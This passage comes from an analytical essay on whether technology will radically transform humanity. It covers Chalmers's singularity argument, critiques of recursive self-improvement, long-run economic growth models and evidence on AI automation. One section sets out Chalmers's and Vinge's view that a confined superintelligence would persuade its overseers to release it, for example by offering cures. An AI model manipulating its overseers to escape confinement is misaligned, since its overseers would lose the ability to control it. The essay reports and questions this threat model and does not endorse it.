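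Chalmers thinks that motivational defeaters are the most likely. People might lose interest in creating AI as it gets closer, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. An AI+ might also decline to create a more powerful successor, either because it was intelligent enough to see that doing so was against its interests or because its designers had made it unwilling. A supporter of the argument could reply that it takes only one AI+ that wants to create something greater. Chalmers accepts that one might be enough if it came first, but otherwise other AI+ systems might be able to control it.

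So his conclusion is conditional on the absence of defeaters. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) summarises it as the claim that superintelligence is likely but not quite inevitable. Even "likely" goes beyond the argument, because the likelihood of superintelligence depends on how probable the defeaters are. Chalmers says only that a singularity is "certainly not out of the question". By his count, about four of the 26 commentaries wholeheartedly endorsed the view that a singularity is likely, and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical.

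One of the four was by Tipler, who argued that physics makes a singularity inevitable. Chalmers did not feel qualified to judge the physics, but he pointed out that even if machines must one day steer the collapse of the universe, Tipler had not shown that they would need greater-than-human intelligence to do it.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

In a simple model, whether the proportionality thesis holds depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as capable. If *r* is ½, total research has to quadruple to make software twice as capable.

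Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software that is twice as capable does research twice as fast. Each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the total has to grow by that factor every time. But the researchers are now working at twice the speed. The time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is therefore:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

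If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Small differences in *r* have large effects after several doublings. The last column of the table gives the time for ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as capable, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

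| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 1.3 years |

In this model, feedback can accelerate progress even though research keeps getting harder. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 78 per cent more research than the one before, but the supply of research grows by 100 per cent, so progress speeds up.

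When *r* is below 1, improvement slows but never stops, so this failure is milder than the one in Chalmers's example of halving percentages. Such a process could still transform human life eventually, but if *r* were as low as 0.4, it would not do so within the decades he allows for his third premise.

The model leaves out computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes many chips, and software that thinks twice as fast does not have twice as many chips to experiment on. If experiments limit the pace of research, that pace will not double when capability does. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If training a new model takes three months, faster thinking can shorten only the time between training runs.

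The model also omits physical limits. At *r* = 1.2 the doubling times add up to a finite total, so if the first doubling takes six months, the model predicts infinite capability after about four and a half years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, and it matters whether this happens before or after machines far surpass people. The model also treats halving the cost of running software as equivalent to doubling its capability. Halving the cost lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers for the same money, but two researchers do not always make up for a single better one.

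Some of these omissions make the model too pessimistic. Companies can buy more chips and hire more people, and either would keep research going when it would slow down with feedback alone.

### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, instead questions whether their intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. He gives five reasons for doubt:

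- Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that densely packed circuits give off.
- Huge increases in computing power have led to much smaller increases in performance.

He explains bottlenecks with arithmetic from computer science. If nine-tenths of a program's work can be made as fast as you like but the other tenth cannot be sped up, the whole program will never run more than ten times faster. The same kind of limit applies to research in which one step is hard to automate.

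He illustrates his warning about extrapolation with population growth. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

To support the last reason, Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds hard to believe.

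This evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times as much. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument might succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Neither writer has a measure of general intelligence that would show which scale is right.

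Thorstad's objections to the Turing example are stronger. The example concerns one moment at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also infers the ability to design machines from intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. And since Turing did, it is odd to call the difference between his design abilities and an average person's small.

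When Riley Harris summarized the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed to work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They showed that growth can accelerate without limit even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can replace human workers and people can turn economic output into more AI. The same effect occurs in the model when *r* is above 1. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. The defender said they were one of his five reasons to want a strong argument, and that he had found no argument strong enough.

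Another commenter doubted the bottlenecks, because researchers can often substitute one resource for another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. This is a fair point about data and algorithms, but it is less convincing about chip factories, for which clever software is a poor substitute. A third commenter argued that human beings must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design anything more intelligent than themselves, since our ancestors had only just become able to do science. If so, intelligence far greater than ours may be possible, but we still would not know how quickly machines could reach it.

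In the abstract of a working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is closer to what he establishes. He shows that Chalmers has not proved the proportionality thesis, but not that growth will be slow.

Slow growth would not necessarily prevent a transformation either. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Growth that slow would refute a prediction of an explosion within months, but not the claim that technology will transform humanity at some point, which has no deadline.

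### Is the feedback already running?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58 per cent chance that *r* is above 1. They give about a 60 per cent chance that, once AI fully automated AI research, software improvements would bring more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would bring more than ten years' worth in that time.

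The range matters more than the middle estimate because it includes both the 9,000 years and the sixteen months in the table. It is therefore consistent with feedback that fades almost immediately and with feedback that keeps accelerating progress. The estimates also come from periods when people did the research with growing amounts of computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas and how much from being able to test more of them. The distinction would matter if AI multiplied the number of ideas but not the computing power available to test them.

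Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more direct evidence of how much research AI now does. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

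These increases are very fast, but they measure AI's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. Even if the 26 per cent now took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Writing code is also just one part of research, and a program can write many more lines than a person would for the same result. Both figures come from the company, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent.

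The model gives a rough idea of how much further automation would have to go. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research, and doubling its capability multiplies the speed of the whole by 2^f, because people do the rest no faster. Feedback then sustains itself only if *r* × *f* is greater than 1. With *r* at 1.2, AI would have to do more than about 83 per cent of the work. With *f* at 0.26, *r* would have to be above 3.8, which is just outside Forethought's range. Anthropic did not design its measure for this use, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that in August 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, but that without more people and chips each doubling would still take longer than the last.

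The same calculation does not support expecting this to remain true for long. The share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. It could reach the threshold in another six months or take many times longer, depending on whether the remaining work is of the same kind. The tasks that people still lead, such as choosing what to study, may be the hardest to hand over.

### From superintelligence to a transformed humanity

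If all three premises are true and no defeater appears, there will be a superintelligence. But the argument does not imply that anyone's lifespan, mental capacity or control over experience will change. The superintelligence could transform humanity only if someone let it affect the world and human beings still existed.

Chalmers discusses withholding the first of these by running early AI systems inside a simulated world, cut off from ours, and watching how they behave before letting them out. While they were confined, superintelligence could exist without changing human life. He doubts that this could last, because a system that has no effect on us is useless, and even looking at it lets information out. A superintelligence that could communicate with people would work out what to tell them to get released, perhaps offering to cure diseases, and he concludes that "if it wants to escape,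 it almost certainly will." Vinge thought confinement impractical for a similar reason. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and expects that the prisoner would soon come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

Both are probably right that permanent confinement would be difficult, but a machine that escaped would not necessarily have enormous powers. Thorstad asks why a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people should have the godlike abilities that writers often attribute to it. Such a machine might design a treatment for ageing in an afternoon and still have to wait years to learn whether patients lived longer.

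Human survival is a separate condition. Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Only some of these involve a radical transformation of humanity.

Integration would clearly transform humanity radically. People would become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading, and Chalmers expects that they would eventually have to give up their biological brains to keep up with the machines. Isolation might leave people much as they are now, with little or no contact with the machines. The effect of inferiority would depend on the machines. If they cared about human happiness, they might end ageing and most suffering, which would be enough for a posthuman condition, but if they were indifferent, people might keep the same lifespans and minds and have much less power.

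The definition of transformation used here excludes extinction, though a broader one could include it. Vinge's prediction that the human era will end covers both physical extinction and people becoming something greater, so almost any outcome with superintelligence would fulfil it. This makes the prediction more likely to come true, but it no longer describes what human life will be like. Under the narrower definition, a more powerful superintelligence makes transformation more likely if people survive, but it might also make them less likely to survive.

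Chalmers gives no probabilities for the four outcomes. He considers which would be best for us and favours integration by gradual uploading, in which parts of the brain are replaced one at a time. He thinks the outcome will depend largely on what the first machines value. He says that if a system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we would have no reason to expect people to survive in the long run.

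## The argument from continued growth

Chalmers's argument depends on somebody building a machine as intelligent as a person. Many people who expect a transformation rely on a condition that sounds more modest, that technology will keep developing as it has so far. Fisher and Severini count this among the assumptions of the "weak transformationalist". But the world economy, the number of researchers and the abilities of AI systems have been growing in different ways, so the condition means little until somebody specifies which trend will continue.

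### Why 2 per cent cannot last

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, begins with the economy. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), takes 2 per cent a year as the growth rate of the richest countries. The world as a whole grows faster, because poorer countries are catching up. At 2 per cent an economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of:

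1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky cites a similar calculation in which energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

He concludes that steady growth must eventually end in explosion, stagnation or collapse. An explosion would be brief, since an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

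Some readers objected that people can create value without using more material, as a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky defended his calculation in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already allowed in the original essay that people might develop the technology to support several world economies per atom, but said that this would require a far more radical change in human life than any so far. So if 2 per cent growth continued for 8,200 years, a radical transformation would almost certainly occur during that time. But his arithmetic makes it very improbable that growth will continue at that rate for so long.

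Other readers asked why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom the present growth rate has only just begun. This is a good reason to think our period unusual, but it doesn't tell us when the period will end. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2 per cent is too high a rate to last 8,200 years. Growth might simply fade. If the rate halved every century, the economy would level off at about seventeen times its present size. That is stagnation in Karnofsky's sense, but people living through the next century wouldn't call it that, because the economy would grow about fourfold in that time.

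People can also become much richer without being transformed. Average world income has risen more than tenfold since 1820, but none of the specific posthuman features Bostrom lists has arrived.

### Hanson's growth modes

Karnofsky thinks an explosion is a serious possibility because growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most of the early estimates come from population figures, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until the last century or two. He found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the whole series well.

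| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another transition of similar size happened, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Within six years of the change becoming noticeable, output would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

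In the May 2000 version, Hanson wrote that, for anyone who takes the model seriously, it "seems hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely within a century. By December he had changed the abstract to say that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because history contains only two transitions between economic modes, and Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. His dates for the next transition also vary with what he assumes the modes have in common. Some, such as 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote, and others fall between 2067 and 2120.

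World output has grown more slowly since 2000 than Hanson's formula predicts. The formula, in which the change from farming to industry is gradual, gives growth of about 5 per cent a year in 2000 and 5.5 per cent in 2020, but output took about nineteen years to double after 2000, which is less than 4 per cent a year. If nineteen years is the true doubling time of the industrial mode, growth became about 48 times faster in the last jump, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about five months. That would still be extremely fast, but the model does not imply that the jump must happen.

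### Growth that reaches infinity

The history might also be one continuous acceleration, as Karnofsky notes in his Cold Takes blog post *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*. David Roodman examined this possibility in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. His data run from 10,000 BC, when he estimates world output was $1.6 billion (four million people producing $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

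Roodman's model lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks. When he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, actual output stayed mainly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output reached infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either side, and the probability that it never would was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

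Infinity appears because of how the growth rate depends on output. At a constant growth rate, output is very large after a long time but finite at every date. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to output, Y:

dY/dt = kY², so Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when t is 1/(kY₀). If growth starts at 3 per cent a year, that happens after about 33 years. The first doubling takes about seventeen years, the next about eight and the next about four, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 33 years. If the growth rate is instead proportional to Yᵇ, for any *b* above zero, output still becomes infinite after 1/(*b* × the initial growth rate) years, so a weaker dependence only postpones the date. Roodman's figures for his best-fit curve imply a *b* of about 0.56, which means the growth rate rises by almost half each time output doubles.

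Roodman uses a small example to show that this is more than curve-fitting. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers, machines and skills double the output, and twice as much technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. People then have four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. The standard growth model, developed by Robert Solow in the 1950s, does not produce this result because he assumed that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, for reasons outside the model.

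Infinite output is impossible, so the model must stop describing the world before 2047. That has already happened to the population curve that Thorstad cites. The curve comes from *Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, and reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not believe this would happen and used the equation to get attention. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. For most of history, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke once richer families began having fewer children, as Tom Davidson argued in a later report for Open Philanthropy.

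Roodman suggests reading an infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out is about to matter. For example, new techniques take time to spread, and that alone would keep output finite. Natural resources might matter too, and when he added them to a version of the model, output shot up, exhausted the resources and crashed. A model can therefore reproduce past acceleration and still predict a collapse. He takes all this as evidence that the human economy is unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide. He does not treat 2047 as a forecast.

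Recent growth has also been slower than the long acceleration implies. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90 per cent of the simulations that Roodman ran from the preceding data, but since 1990 it has been consistently low relative to the simulations. His best-fit curve implies growth of about 6.4 per cent in 2019 and 8.5 per cent in 2026, while the actual rate has been about 3 per cent. This could be a pause, like others that ended in a burst of innovation, and Roodman says it is hard to tell. But for the long acceleration to continue, the trend of the last half-century would have to change.

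### Ideas and the people who have them

One explanation for the slowdown is that each further step takes more research. In the 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. For computer chips, they calculated how many researchers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers could have hired with their combined research spending, at the wage of highly skilled workers.

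On this measure, the 18-fold rise in the effort behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 means that research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose research counts. The lowest estimate, which counts firms' spending only in proportion to their semiconductor patents, is still a large 8-fold fall. The fall for Intel alone is 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel was a tiny company in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

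Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the cases they studied. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Research on corn seed also rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but corn yields grew at about the same pace throughout. Cotton was an exception, since its research productivity rose slightly when the measure included work on pests and weeds.

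The paper defines an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, so "harder to find" means that sustaining a constant percentage growth rate takes more and more effort, not that discovery is coming to an end. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that we should expect at least exponential growth, and gives Moore's law as a long-lasting example. Moore's law is a fair example, but the effort behind it also grew exponentially.

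Some important things have never grown exponentially. Bloom and colleagues cite a finding by James Oeppen and James Vaupel that female life expectancy in the longest-lived country has risen steadily by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. It is now about 88, and if it keeps rising at that rate, it will pass Bostrom's threshold of 500 years in about 1,700 years.

The supply of researchers may also shrink. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) points out that women in rich countries have 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population constant, and that fertility is falling in most other places. He asks what happens to growth if the world's population declines permanently.

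Suppose that income per person is growing by 1 per cent a year and that population starts falling by 1 per cent a year. In the more optimistic of Jones's two models, ideas never get harder to find, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. As the population shrinks the growth rate shrinks with it, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount, like the hazards that halve every century. Income levels off at *e*, or about 2.7, times its present level. In the other model ideas do get harder to find, at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated, and the limit is:

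(1 + 3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

With a different allowance for duplicated research, the limit is about 1.9, so all future research would make people only 60 to 90 per cent richer than they are now, while the population gradually fell to zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

Whether the population grows or shrinks matters more here than its size. A constant population, however small, would keep having ideas, and in Jones's models its income would rise without limit, though possibly more and more slowly. He says his results are "not a forecast". Groups with many children might come to make up more of the population, or medicine might reduce mortality to zero, which would itself be a radical transformation. But For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* reports a calculation that 1.7 points of America's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary changes, including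 better education and a rising share of workers in research, which cannot pass 100 per cent.

### Researchers that money can buy

Jones names one more way out: AI might do the research. In his model, income grows in the long run at about a third of the rate at which the number of researchers grows. If that number rises by 1 per cent a year, income grows by about a third of a per cent a year. If companies could build enough AI researchers to raise the number by 30 per cent a year, income would grow by about 10 per cent a year.

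AI that can do practically any job would restore the loop that broke when families got smaller, because output could again buy more workers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether such AI could produce "explosive" growth (defined as more than 30 per cent a year). Suppose an economy doubles its machines, including its AI workers, and doubles its research. If twice the machines give twice the output, and the extra research raises productivity by about 25 per cent, as Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply, output rises 2.5-fold. That is more than enough to double machines and research again, so growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

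Growth would accelerate even if twice as many machines produced somewhat less than twice the output. Erdil and Besiroglu model output as proportional to Kᵝ, where K is the stock of machines, and find that growth accelerates if β is above 0.68.

They also argue that growth could be explosive without any new ideas, because AI workers would be cheap. From an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, they calculate that hardware of that power would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that price, the economy would grow by over 30 per cent a year if people saved a fifth of their income, a normal rate. The result depends heavily on the estimate. If matching a worker took ten times as much computing, the cost would be $150,000, and by the same formula people would have to save everything they earned.

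In *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that such models are too sensitive to small changes in returns. When output depends only on things people can accumulate, its growth accelerates towards infinity if returns are slightly increasing and slows if they are slightly diminishing. The objection is right about infinity, but it matters less for transformation. If returns were slightly diminishing, with β at 0.95, and nobody had any new ideas, each doubling of the machines would reduce the growth rate by only about 3 per cent, so the economy would grow about 500,000-fold before the rate had halved.

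A more serious difficulty is the assumption that AI can do practically any job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar growth model to AI research. As in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, any tasks that still need people eventually limit the rate of progress. The model also implies that greater capability alone cannot sustain acceleration. AI must also become cheaper to run, because otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed population cannot keep growth exponential. Even falling running costs accelerate progress only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of automated labour, the same condition as in the software model in Chalmers's argument.

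Automation might even slow discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. As these firms give AI a larger share of the research, they choose to combine ideas that are closer together. In the paper's simulation, knowledge grows more slowly once automation passes a certain level. This is a possibility within one model with assumed functions, and nobody has yet observed it.

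Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even". They warn against confidence in that figure, because regulation might hold AI back, land and energy might run short, and the models have never been tested in such conditions.

### The trend in what AI can do

The evidence that AI might replace workers comes mostly from tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

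The measured growth rate depends on the starting date. In the January table, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will get there in 2030.

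METR itself gives reasons for caution. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also says that its present tasks cannot reliably measure values above 16 hours. The best systems now exceed that limit, so nobody can tell whether the trend still holds. The tasks are mainly software problems with clear criteria for success, unlike much paid work. The values are also based on a 50 per cent success rate, which would be too low for most jobs.

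Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, against 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, close to the same pace. However, individual tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress, and they can contain mistakes. Epoch's revision of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, dealt with errors in 42 per cent of them.

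The index has therefore risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially, although both cover much the same systems. The same problem of scale arose with Elo ratings in chess. Neither measure has units that translate into economic output, so neither shows whether AI is on course to double the growth rate or raise it tenfold.

### From ability to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such tests are little help in predicting when AI will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products, and both from the time people and organisations take to adopt the products and rearrange their work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors at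 first, because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The gains came some forty years later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that tests often measure what is easy to test. A system can pass the bar exam and still be a poor lawyer, since practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety rules and the need for reliability to keep adoption slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

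Data from 2026 mostly support them so far. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported figures showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would pass 50 per cent in about 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37 per cent.

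In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the gain from faster coding was lost because the rest of the work of making something people want did not speed up as much.

This slowness may not last, for two reasons. Factories had to wait for builders and electricians, but a company can start using a better AI model the day it comes out, through software it already has. And if AI became able to do whole jobs, new companies could use it from the start and compete with firms that were slow to reorganise. Even if adoption stays slow, that would only delay the transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects over several decades, so their argument counts against a sudden transformation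 much more than against an eventual one.

### What "the trend continues" can mean

Someone who says that transformation will come if the trend continues could be assuming that the growth rate, its acceleration, or the amount of research stays constant. Suppose that income per person now grows by 2 per cent a year. The table shows what multiple of its present level income would reach in each case, using the strength of acceleration in Roodman's curve and the rate at which Bloom and colleagues found ideas getting harder to find.

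| What stays constant | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 8,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 2.7 | 7.2 | 3 × 10⁷⁰ |
| Rate of acceleration | 4.3 | infinite after 89 years | |
| Number of researchers | 1.6 | 1.9 | 8 |

People in rich countries are used to steady growth, and its continuation supports a confident prediction that technology will radically transform humanity, though not a prediction of when. After a thousand years of such growth, people would be about 400 million times richer, and it is hard to imagine that they would still have ordinary lifespans and minds. But a century of growth could make people richer without transforming them, and sustaining growth requires ever more researchers.

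If growth is steadily accelerating, there is reason to expect a transformation within the lifetime of people now alive. But this reading fits recent economic data less well than the others do, and it requires AI to replace the growing population that drove the acceleration in the past.

If people keep up their present research effort, progress continues but keeps slowing, and a posthuman condition might be thousands of years away or might never come. This is the only one of the three trends that people could continue without adding and paying for more and more researchers, human or artificial.

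## Mechanize's argument that competition leaves no choice

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are the three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They think that even if continued growth depends on people paying for more and more research, competition prevents those people from deciding to stop. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that somebody will build AI that fully replaces human workers, and that everyone else can only hasten or delay it.

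This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic or under pressures that no one controls, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Barnett and his co-founders reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain who chooses a course. They compare it to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has three steps:

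1. People discover technologies rather than freely designing them. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so societies develop roughly the same ones in roughly the same order.
2. No society can permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
3. AI that fully replaces workers will offer such advantages, so somebody will build it.

In the last step of its argument, Mechanize compares two ways of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. With robots that need no help, a company can clean a thousand rooms at once without employing anyone. Mechanize thinks the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

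In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues write that AI which replaces workers "will likely be far more competitive", and infer that its creation is inevitable, but a premise that is only likely can't show that. In 2023, two of them, Erdil and Besiroglu, put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. They could consistently hold both views, since the essay gives no date, but the earlier figure is the better guide to this century.

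The essay treats full automation as inevitable and a radical transformation of humanity as possible. Automation alone would not be such a transformation, because people without jobs could still have ordinary minds and lifespans. But the founders expect automation to lead to a radical transformation. They say that it "could dramatically extend" lives and that people "might even" gain the ability to eliminate suffering and improve their own minds.

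Mechanize has a commercial interest in its argument. It makes simulated work tasks on which AI developers train their systems, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". In *Technocalvinism*, the longest reply to the essay, Drago (2025) argues that the company has to persuade scarce engineers that its path is predestined because it cannot succeed without them. Luke Drago also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual people. These interests don't refute either argument, but they are a reason to look for cases that each writer left out. Barnett did not invent his view to promote the company. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher quotes a comment from about 2023 in which Barnett already expected AI and robots to go from accounting for a tenth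 of economic output to nearly all of it within ten years.

### Inventors who arrive together

The main evidence for the first step is that separate inventors often make the same invention at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that manufacturers still use to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

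Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 of them. At least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

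Barnett and colleagues quote Robert Merton on how common multiple discoveries are, but they leave out his condition about attention and say only that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. The omission matters because a government can do little about knowledge that people already have, but it can change what they work on by funding some research and forbidding other research.

Kevin Kelly made the fullest popular case for inevitability in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He accepts that only the general form of an invention is inevitable. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Edison, all with different filaments, wires and bases. During the Second World War, six teams isolated from each other worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Only two of them used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. This concession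 is harmless to a prediction of radical transformation, because if somebody is bound to find a way to control ageing, it matters little which drug does it.

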